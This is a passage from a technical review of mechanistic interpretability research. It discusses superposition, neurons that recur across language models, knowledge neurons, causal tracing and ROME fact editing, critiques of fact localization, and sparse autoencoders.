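A later layer can detect a feature by adding the activations of its two neurons, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. A text about insulin activates neurons 1 and 2, so the result for insulin is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A patent claim activates only neuron 1 of that pair, so the result for insulin is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A French recipe activates neither, which gives −1, replaced with zero. The model identifies all six features correctly, although every neuron responds to three unrelated subjects.

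A researcher who compared only medical texts with French recipes would find neuron 1 perfectly selective for medicine. Switching it off would remove the insulin feature, but also the features for patent claims and Norse myths, which the researcher hadn't tested.

The scheme fails when two features occur together. A French recipe for diabetics that mentions insulin activates all four neurons, so all six features seem to be present. This happens less often when the features are rarer. If each appears independently in 30 per cent of texts, two or more coincide in 58 per cent of texts, compared with only 0.15 per cent if each appears in 1 per cent.

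Rare features are the most likely to share neurons, mainly because they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has two features and one hidden dimension. The dimension can represent the first feature alone, with weights $[1, 0]$, or both features with opposite signs, with weights $[1, -1]$. If both features occur at once when they share the dimension, they cancel and the model misses both.

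A simplified calculation shows when sharing pays. Let each feature have the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and let a squared error on the second feature count $I$ times as much as one on the first. Then

$$\text{cost of dropping the second feature} = Ip, \qquad \text{cost of sharing} = (1+I)\,p^2$$

and sharing is cheaper when $p < I/(1+I)$. For two equally important features that each occur 1 per cent of the time, dropping one costs 0.01 and sharing costs 0.0002. If they occur 60 per cent of the time, sharing costs 0.72 and dropping one costs 0.6, so the model does better to give the dimension to a single feature.

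Larger toy models behave similarly. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes how a network of fixed size can represent more features as they become rarer. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a network can keep its features fully separate only if it represents no more of them than it has dimensions. Beyond that number, their vectors must overlap, and the network may still drop some features.

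Specialised details, such as a particular drug interaction, are usually rare in general text. Recognising one therefore helps the model predict fewer tokens than recognising medical text as a whole does. A model might have a dedicated neuron for medical text, while individual medical facts share neurons with facts from other fields. The French neuron is consistent with the first half of this hypothesis. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language or text type matters for so many tokens that the model benefits from using a whole neuron for it to avoid interference.

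They also found superposition in real models. They probed for 21 two-word phrases such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many neurons distinguished a phrase from its parts almost perfectly, but a wider search showed that each also responded to many other phrases. For "social security", adding the activations of three such neurons from one layer separated the phrase almost completely from every other combination in their data. Two-word phrases are well suited to this arrangement because no two can end at the same token.

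Gurnee and colleagues conclude that superposition is heaviest in roughly the first quarter of the layers, whereas Voita and colleagues found dedicated word detectors in the early layers and argued that the later layers are more crowded. They studied different models and features, so both may be right. A model's vocabulary has a limited number of tokens, so a very large model can dedicate neurons to some of them, but there are vastly more possible phrases. Finding a few thousand detectors also does not show that the neurons around them are equally specialised.

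### Neurons for rare tokens

Even if rare features mostly share neurons, those neurons might still form a group that handles rare material. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) looked for such a group in the last feed-forward layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models, and tested whether its neurons form separate modules or are scattered but act together.

The researchers defined rare tokens as those below the 15th percentile of frequency, excluding the very rarest, which behaved erratically. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured how much the prediction error on rare tokens rose or fell. About 1 per cent of the neurons had an unusually large effect. Among the remaining neurons, ranked by effect size, the effect declined smoothly and then dropped steeply. The same test on common tokens showed no such group of unusually influential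 neurons.

The researchers chose these neurons for their effect on predictions, so the neurons don't necessarily respond to rare words in the input. The researchers measured only the size of this effect, so a neuron also counts if removing it improves the predictions.

To test for coordination, the team counted the independent patterns needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the group's activations. If every neuron acted alone, there would be almost as many patterns as neurons. The ratio of patterns to neurons was between 0.72 and 0.81 for the rare-token neurons and between 0.82 and 0.90 for random ones, which suggests that the rare-token neurons are modestly coordinated.

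The evidence against modules is weaker than the paper claims. The team linked neurons whose activations shared information, then scored how sharply the resulting network divides into clusters, with higher scores for clearer clusters.

| Model | Rare-token neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.31 | 0.19 |
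| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Liu, Wang and Li conclude that the neurons don't cluster, because only the difference for Pythia-2.8B was statistically significant. But the rare-token neurons scored higher in all five models, by about half or more. If there were no real difference and the models were independent, these neurons would score higher in all five about 3 per cent of the time. They also call the neurons "spatially distributed", but this test measures which neurons vary together. Neurons in a feed-forward layer have no meaningful positions, since renumbering them leaves the model's output unchanged.

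The test of attention is more convincing. If rare tokens had a dedicated route to these neurons, removing the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) on that route should change the neurons' activations more than removing other heads. Removing a selected head had no more effect than removing a random one, while removing all the heads in a layer reduced the activations by 45 to 50 per cent. Attention to rare and common tokens was very similar (correlation 0.89). The neurons seem to receive their input through the ordinary routes, but whether they form clusters remains unsettled.

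The results also provide little evidence about any particular field, because a rare token may be a surname or an odd spelling, and models often split long medical terms into fragments that are common in other words.

### Neurons that recur across models

A neuron may respond to a particular mixture of features only because of accidents in one training run. But if it responds to something that matters in the training text, a similar neuron should appear in other models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for these recurring neurons, which they call Rosetta neurons, in Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

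For each comparison, they took two models of similar size from different families and ran the same 10 million tokens from the Pile through both. The two models may split a word differently, so the team divided the text only where both had a boundary and averaged the activations within each piece. For neuron $u$ in one model and $v$ in the other, they then computed the correlation over all $T$ pieces:

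$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{m^u_t-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{m^v_t-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $m^u_t$ is the activation of $u$ on piece $t$, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are its average and standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall together in proportion.

A neuron's nearest neighbour is the neuron in the other model with which it correlates most strongly. Two neurons match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. Suppose neuron A's nearest neighbour is X, with a correlation of 0.7, but X's nearest neighbour is B, with a correlation of 0.9. A stays unmatched, and B and X match if X is also B's nearest neighbour. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so weakly correlated pairs could match. However, when the team scrambled the order of the text pieces for one model, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number did not grow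 steadily with model size. Untrained networks also produced very few matches.

In trained models, the number of recurring neurons grew as a power of model size:

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With 50 times as many neurons, the formula gives between 7 and 15 times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to between 14 and 31 per cent of its earlier value. The curves fit the data very closely ($R^2$ around 0.99), but each rests on only three to six pairs or groups of models. When the team required a neuron to recur in three families, they found the same kind of growth.

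Image models gave exponents in the same range, except for DINOv3, which showed no steady growth. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its developers placed extra constraints on its internal representations during training. The pattern may therefore depend on the training method as well as on model size.

### Why their number grows more slowly than the model

Dravid and colleagues attribute the slow growth to features competing for clean neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each helps prediction, with $r = 1$ the most important, and assume that importance falls as $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. An isolation score $s_r$ measures how cleanly the best neuron for feature $r$ represents it. It is the variance in that neuron's activation due to the feature, divided by the variance due to everything else.

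A network with $N$ neurons has a limited amount of isolation to distribute, proportional to $N$. Making a blurred feature cleaner helps a lot at first and then less and less, so the benefit is logarithmic:

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\ \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must bring the same benefit for every feature that receives any. That benefit is $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$. If $r_0$ is the rank at which isolation runs out, setting the benefit equal to its value there gives

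$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad\text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad\text{beyond}$$

To find $r_0$, replace the sum in the budget by an integral:

$$\int_1^{r_0} s_r\,dr \;=\; \frac{r_0^{\beta}-\beta r_0}{\beta-1}+1 \;=\; \kappa N$$

For large $r_0$ the term $r_0^{\beta}$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. A feature produces a recurring neuron if its isolation reaches a threshold $\tau$. Requiring $\tau > 1$ ensures that no neuron counts for two features. Features up to rank $r_\tau = r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$ reach this threshold. Since $r_\tau$ is a fixed fraction of $r_0$, the number of recurring neurons also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

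When $\beta = 2$, the integral is exactly $(r_0-1)^2$. If $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau = 3$, a network with 10,000 neurons has $r_0 = 101$ and one with 40,000 has $r_0 = 201$.

| | 10,000 neurons | 40,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of feature 10 | 101 | 403 |
| Isolation of feature 75 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Isolation of feature 150 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Isolation of feature 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurring neurons | about 50 | about 100 |
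| Share of all neurons | 0.5% | 0.25% |

Quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the number that recur but halves their share of the total. Feature 10 becomes cleaner and feature 75 passes the threshold, while feature 1,000 stays in superposition. The theory also predicts that matching neurons have a correlation of $1/(1+1/s)$ if their feature has the same isolation $s$ in both models. This correlation is 0.75 at the threshold and 0.44 for an isolation of 0.8.

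The argument explains the form of the growth, but the team didn't measure how important features are in real text. Instead, they inferred $\beta$ from the observed exponents, which gave values between about 1.4 and 2. Their simulation reproduces the predicted growth, but they built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons. The simulation therefore shows that matching by nearest neighbours can recover such a pattern, but it doesn't show whether language models distribute their neurons this way.

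### Greater selectivity, and a shift towards code and mathematics

The theory predicts that recurring neurons become cleaner as models grow, while the rest stay mixed. To test this, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with every token's vector in the model's final matrix. They then calculated excess kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens stand far out from the others. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, its average rose with model size for recurring neurons and stayed near zero for other neurons. Because the statistic measures only effects on output tokens, a neuron that slightly raised the scores of thousands of medical words would have low kurtosis even if it responded only to medicine.

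The team then checked which kinds of text activate the recurring neurons. They took the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly and sorted them into five categories by source. To correct for category size, they divided each category's share of these examples by its share of the tokens. Code made up 12 per cent of the tokens, so a value of 2 for code would mean that 24 per cent of these examples were code.

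In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics made up more of the strongest examples, while general prose and conversation made up less. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the larger ones had not seen more code. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift. Randomly chosen non-recurring neurons did not show this shift, which is evidence against the idea that all neurons respond more to code as models grow.

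This agrees with the capacity argument, in which larger models can isolate features further down the ranking. But all the code came from GitHub and all the mathematics from a single dataset, so some neurons may respond to the format of those sources. The categories are also coarse. One category, formal and scientific text, combines medical papers, court opinions, patents and physics, so the results can't show whether neurons for medicine or law recur.

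### The JavaScript neuron

Dravid and colleagues tested one recurring neuron in Pythia-6.9B in more detail. The examples from the Pile that activated it most strongly were JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The team chose this neuron before looking at the test data, and used the same rule to pick a non-recurring neuron from the same layer whose strongest examples also seemed to be JavaScript.

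Researchers used each neuron to select functions from a collection in six programming languages. They averaged the neuron's activation over each function, then took the highest-scoring functions until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They trained GPT-2 1.5B, which had seen little code, on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript.

| Training text chosen by | F1 for JavaScript | Perplexity on new JavaScript |
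|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-recurring neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Recurring neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The recurring neuron selected almost only JavaScript, and the resulting model was as good as one trained with the true labels, within the margin of error. The non-recurring neuron selected a good deal of code in PHP, another web language. Its F1 was barely better than chance, but its selection still led to lower perplexity than random selection did, probably because the languages it tended to select resemble JavaScript.

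Judging by the examples that activated them most strongly, both neurons looked like JavaScript neurons, but the test showed that only one was. Checking whether a neuron recurs across models may help choose between such candidates, although one pair of neurons is too few to tell how often this works.

A neuron can recognise JavaScript without storing knowledge of it, just as a person can identify Finnish from its double vowels without understanding a word. This experiment used the neuron only to sort the texts, and GPT-2 learned JavaScript from the texts themselves. The experiment didn't involve switching the neuron off in Pythia, so it doesn't show whether Pythia needs the neuron to write JavaScript, let alone whether the neuron's weights contain any of the language's rules.

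## Tracing a single fact to neurons

It is easier to test where a model stores a single fact than where it stores its knowledge of a whole domain, because nobody can list everything the model has learned about JavaScript or medicine. If a model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", researchers can measure the probability of that word, change something inside the model and measure it again. They can also check whether the model still completes "The capital of Norway is" with "Oslo".

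### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed a method for finding the few neurons that express a given fact. They used BERT-base, an older model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. It has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each.

The search starts with a prompt that leaves out the answer, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Each neuron gets an attribution score, which measures how much it contributed to the probability of "Dublin". The method keeps the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score for that prompt. It then repeats the search with other wordings of the same fact, using between eight and nine on average, and keeps only the neurons that recur in most of them. This should remove neurons that respond only to a particular phrase.

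The score comes from integrated gradients, a general method for explaining the output of neural networks. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to $w$, and let $\bar w$ be its actual activation. Then

$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha$$

where $P'$ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its actual value, and the integral adds up the changes in probability along the way. The team approximated the integral with 20 steps.

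For a single neuron, the integral has a simple exact value:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The score is therefore how much the probability falls when only that neuron is switched off. It is the result of an ablation on one prompt and, like any ablation, it shows that the answer depends on the neuron but not why.

The formula treats zero as a neutral starting point, but Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *One Mind, Many Tongues* that a neuron with zero activation can still carry information. They instead compute starting values from copies of the prompt, each with one token replaced by a placeholder. They also account for how much each neuron's score varies across wordings and languages. These changes may make the scores more reliable, but the scores still measure a neuron's effect on the answer.

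### A high score without any knowledge of the fact

A small example shows how a neuron can score highly for a fact it does not store. Suppose a model chooses between only three words, "Dublin", "Oslo" and "the". When the residual stream for the Irish prompt reaches a certain layer, their scores are 2, 0 and 3, so earlier layers have already scored "Dublin" above "Oslo". Neuron A is active whenever a name should come next, and it lowers the score of "the" by 4. Neuron B is active only when the text is about Ireland, and it raises the score of "Dublin" by 0.5.

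| | Score of "Dublin" | Score of "Oslo" | Score of "the" | Probability of "Dublin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons active | 2.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.90 |
| Neuron A off | 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.37 |
| Neuron B off | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.84 |

Neuron A's attribution score is 0.53 and neuron B's is 0.06. The cutoff is a fifth of the highest score, or 0.11, so the method keeps neuron A and discards neuron B, the only neuron related to Ireland. Rewording the prompt doesn't help, because the answer is still a name. Neuron A does exactly the same thing when the prompt asks for the capital of Norway and the starting scores of "Dublin" and "Oslo" are swapped, and it scores 0.58. Only comparing different facts would show that neuron A is general-purpose.

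The example also shows why the method integrates the gradient instead of measuring it at one point. Suppose neuron A's activation is 2. Multiplying the activation by the gradient at that point gives only 0.10, because the probability has almost levelled off. This underestimates the neuron's effect by a factor of five.

### What the neurons did in BERT

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.1 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 0.09 neurons, so neurons as general as neuron A were rare in their results. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons, about 30 per cent of a typical fact's total. These shared neurons might represent something like "the answer is a capital city".

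The small number of neurons is partly a product of the method. For each relation, the team adjusted how many wordings of a fact a neuron had to recur in, until the search returned an average of two to five neurons per fact. The search would therefore tend to return only a few neurons even for facts that depended on hundreds.

Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.36 or rise to about 0.66. Changing a comparison set of neurons, which the team chose only because they were highly active, altered the probability by less than 2 per cent. The drop after zeroing is not independent evidence, because the team had selected the knowledge neurons for almost exactly that effect.

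The team also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject. But the team had blanked out the answer in the first group and random words in the second, so a neuron that is active whenever a city name should fill the blank would show the same difference.

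Two further experiments changed the weights. In one, the team tried to replace "Dublin" with another city by subtracting the vector for "Dublin" from the neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the vector for the new city. The new answer became the model's top prediction for 34 per cent of the facts tested, and for none when they changed random neurons instead. This shows that the chosen neurons are active on the prompt and can affect the answer, but not that their original weights contained the word "Dublin", because adding a large "Paris" vector to any sufficiently active neuron near the output would make the model more likely to answer "Paris".

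The other experiment is better evidence about the original weights. The team zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons identified most often for one relation. For places of birth, perplexity rose by 107 per cent on prompts about that relation and by 1 per cent on prompts about others. For countries of citizenship, the figures were 37 and 4 per cent. The model clearly relied on those weights more for the chosen relation than for others. But the weights could help it produce the right kind of answer without storing who was born where.

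### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) located facts by damaging the input and repairing the model's internal state one piece at a time, a method they call causal tracing. Their main model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters and reads text only from left to right.

Each fact requires three kinds of run. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers save all its internal vectors. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about. In the remaining runs, they keep the noise but restore one saved vector at one token and one layer. The effect of that vector is

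$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one vector restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring only the feed-forward layers' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention layers' contributions recovered 1.6.

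Vectors at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is expected because the model is about to answer. The strong effect at the subject's name was surprising. To test whether the feed-forward layers there were responsible, the researchers froze them at their noisy values and restored the stream again. Restoring the stream at lower layers now had very little effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The middle feed-forward layers therefore do something essential between those points.

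Meng and colleagues propose that the middle layers detect the subject and add its stored properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. The knowledge neurons in BERT were nearer the top, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Dai's team used a different kind of model and scored neurons only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer.

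### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Causal tracing examines activations, so the team needed another experiment to study the weights. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the down projection of one feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the whole vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name. The value is the vector that the layer then adds to the residual stream.

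To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first compute its key $k_*$, averaged over 50 random pieces of text placed before the name. They then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its other predictions about the Space Needle as little as possible. Finally, they replace the down projection $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

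where $C$ is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records how strongly neurons are active and which ones are active together. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the layer now produces exactly the new value for the Space Needle.

The matrix $C$ reduces the edit's effect on other facts. Suppose a layer has three neurons, the Space Needle's key is (2, 1, 0) and another building's key is (0, 1, 2). Without $C$, the other building would receive a fifth of the change, because the two keys overlap in the second neuron. If that neuron is active on many subjects and its entry in $C$ is 10, while the other two entries are 1, the share falls to 2.4 per cent. The edit then relies mainly on the first neuron, which is active for the Space Needle but not for the other building.

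A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, to a layer's weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer. A rank-one change can still alter the output vectors of nearly all the neurons in a layer, so a successful ROME edit is not evidence that a few individual neurons store the fact.

The team tested ROME on thousands of false statements. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent.

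| Method | New answer beats the true one | The same, with other wordings | True answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME changed almost every target fact and mostly left facts about similar subjects unchanged. After the researchers edited Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in several contexts, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. Editing knowledge neurons had little effect. On average, edits carried over to other wordings best when made in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified, which the researchers took as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

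### Why a successful edit does not show storage

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether that agreement holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing the fact should work best at the layers where its own trace is strongest. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly, then edited each one with ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by the increase in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. For example, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

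At layer 6, the default for this model, the edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger traces (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results increased this to 94.8 per cent.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the traces to explain. But the team also tested other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even when the team designed the editing task to resemble causal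 tracing as closely as possible, tracing added only about 3 points.

An edit can work in many different layers because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose one layer adds 4 to the score of "Seattle". An edit that makes a different layer add 10 to the score of "Paris" will change the answer, even though the weights that favour "Seattle" are intact. An edit that changes one fact but not related facts is therefore weaker evidence of storage than it seems. It shows that the edited weights can control the fact, but weights in many other layers may also be able to control it.

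Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing useful for showing where the model's activations carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where best to change the weights. They also credit it with showing that the subject's last token is important, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. This fits a conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. But some of the traces in GPT-J were strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well outside the range that ROME normally edits.

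### The same method applied to grammar

If the search for knowledge neurons detects stored facts, it should give a different result for something other than a fact about the world. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the search to grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and looked for neurons in BERT that contributed to the correct choice.

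Researchers found one neuron for plural words and another for singular ones. They identified the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those", and never for nouns paired with "this" or "that". Switching it off also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several". The same happened with "scattered", although it can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to respond to which words tend to appear together rather than strictly to grammatical number.

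The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, and the search traced grammar to a few neurons about as well as it traced facts. Changing these neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2 per cent of the grammar tests, even where it clearly shifted the probabilities.

The experiment shows that the method finds neurons that influence a particular word choice, whether or not that choice depends on a fact. Finding a few neurons in the top layers is therefore not, in itself, a sign of factual knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere, since a model may store both grammar and facts in its feed-forward layers.

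Niu and colleagues also tested whether a ROME edit changes what we would ordinarily call knowledge. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they edited it to give a lawyer instead of a dentist as the person who treats a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, which they do not regard as knowledge.

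How much this counts against storage depends on what one means by knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME changes an association in only one direction, so changing the reverse statement requires a second edit. If the model stores "Canada, capital, Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa, capital of, Canada", editing one should leave the other unchanged. The failure with "tooth pain" is harder to explain this way and suggests that the edit was tied to the word "toothache" instead of its meaning.

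### Neurons that change with the wording

The method of Dai and colleagues assumes that different wordings of a fact depend on the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each fact, they searched for neurons separately with each wording and then computed a consistency score:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

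Suppose three wordings of a fact lead to neurons {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 5, 6, 7} and {1, 2, 8, 9}. Two of the nine neurons appear more than once, so the consistency is 2/9, or 0.22. A fact was classed as inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. In GPT-2, 42 per cent of facts were inconsistent under all three search methods tested, compared with 77 per cent in Llama 3. These percentages depend on the threshold, but even the facts classed as consistent in Llama 3 had an average score of only 0.16 to 0.19.

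They then tried to erase inconsistent facts by setting the weights of the chosen neurons to zero. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Neurons removed | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions left intact | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found with one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found with any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
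| Those chosen for consistency | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Removing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the others. Removing the neurons for every wording worked better but badly damaged the rest of the model. The last row is the team's own improvement. They compute a neuron's average score over all wordings, $\mu$, and the amount by which the score varies, $\sigma$, then rank neurons by

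$$\text{CAS} = \beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma$$

with two constants that set the balance. A neuron therefore ranks highly only if it matters for most wordings. This gave much better results on other wordings with little extra damage, so the inconsistent facts did have some neurons in common, although removing those neurons erased the facts only partly.

Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons often correspond to a question rather than a fact, and that attention helps determine which neurons activate. Alternatively, the model might store several copies of a fact, each activated by different wordings. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations, but both are incompatible with the idea that most facts are stored in a few fixed neurons.

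Evidence also suggests that some neurons affect answers to questions other than those used to find them. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" The experimenters used simple questions to locate neurons for each fact, then switched off both sets while the model answered the combined question. In Llama 3 8B, this made 91.6 per cent of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 3.7 per cent when the same number of random neurons were switched off. The difference was smaller in Llama 2 7B, at 63.9 against 25.5 per cent.

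So neurons found with one question can be important for answering another. But, as with the always-active neurons, a comparison with random neurons can't show that the neurons found are specific to the two facts. Switching off neurons found for an unrelated pair of facts would be a better control.

### The same neurons for different facts

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) compared the neurons for different facts and found that many were the same. The comparison covered only the last of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. Balogh had already identified 27 neurons in that layer that seemed to have general roles, such as raising the scores of common words like "the" or ruling out unlikely candidates. Balogh then used integrated gradients to find the 20 highest-ranking neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of these were among the 27 general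 neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the general neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts.

This is what happens with neuron A in the example above, and it supports Balogh's argument that attribution measures influence, not storage. Balogh acknowledges that some overlap was expected, since general neurons affect many predictions and the method selects for influence. The fact that the same neurons recur for unrelated facts is more informative than the comparison with chance.

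Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh proposes that these neurons push the model towards common words, so removing them lets through an answer already in the residual stream.

The result is odd because, by definition, removing a neuron with a positive attribution score lowers the probability of the right answer. The top 20 may have included neurons with large negative scores, or removing 20 neurons together may have had a different effect from removing each alone. Balogh doesn't say whether the ranking used the sign of the score or only its size. The study is only a loose replication of the original method, since it describes no filter across wordings and removed 20 neurons per prompt, about five times as many as Dai's team typically found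 for a fact.

Another of Balogh's experiments gives more direct evidence against storage in that layer. Balogh added up the contributions of the layer's other neurons on 160 factual prompts to see which words they promoted on their own. The right answer was among the top ten words for only 18 prompts. The neurons promoted "second" after "300,000 km per", but for the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

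These results apply to one layer of one small model. They don't explain why different relations shared so few neurons in BERT, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons there store facts. Balogh suggests that ROME changes how a model routes information without changing the facts it stores. But ROME edits earlier layers, where Balogh found no comparable group of general neurons, so the experiments on the last layer can't settle this.

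## From neurons to features and circuits

Researchers searching for single facts kept finding that the neurons that affect a fact also do other things. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) consider this unavoidable, because Gemma-2 2B has fewer than 240,000 neurons and learned from about two trillion tokens of text. Many researchers have therefore stopped using neurons as the basic unit. They train a second network to extract features from the activations, then trace how those features combine into circuits, small sets of connected units that account for the model's behaviour on a particular task. More recently, others have gone back to neurons and found that circuits built from them are about as small as those built from features, if they measure the neurons before the down projection.

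### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector $x$ from inside the model and rewrites it as a combination of learned features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The vector $x$ can be the neuron activations of one layer or the residual stream. The vector $f$ usually has several times as many entries, one for each feature, and most of them are zero for any given token. Each feature has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which gives the feature's direction. In the classic design, training minimises

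$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

over activations collected from a large amount of text. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat x$, and the second penalises active features. The language model itself doesn't change.

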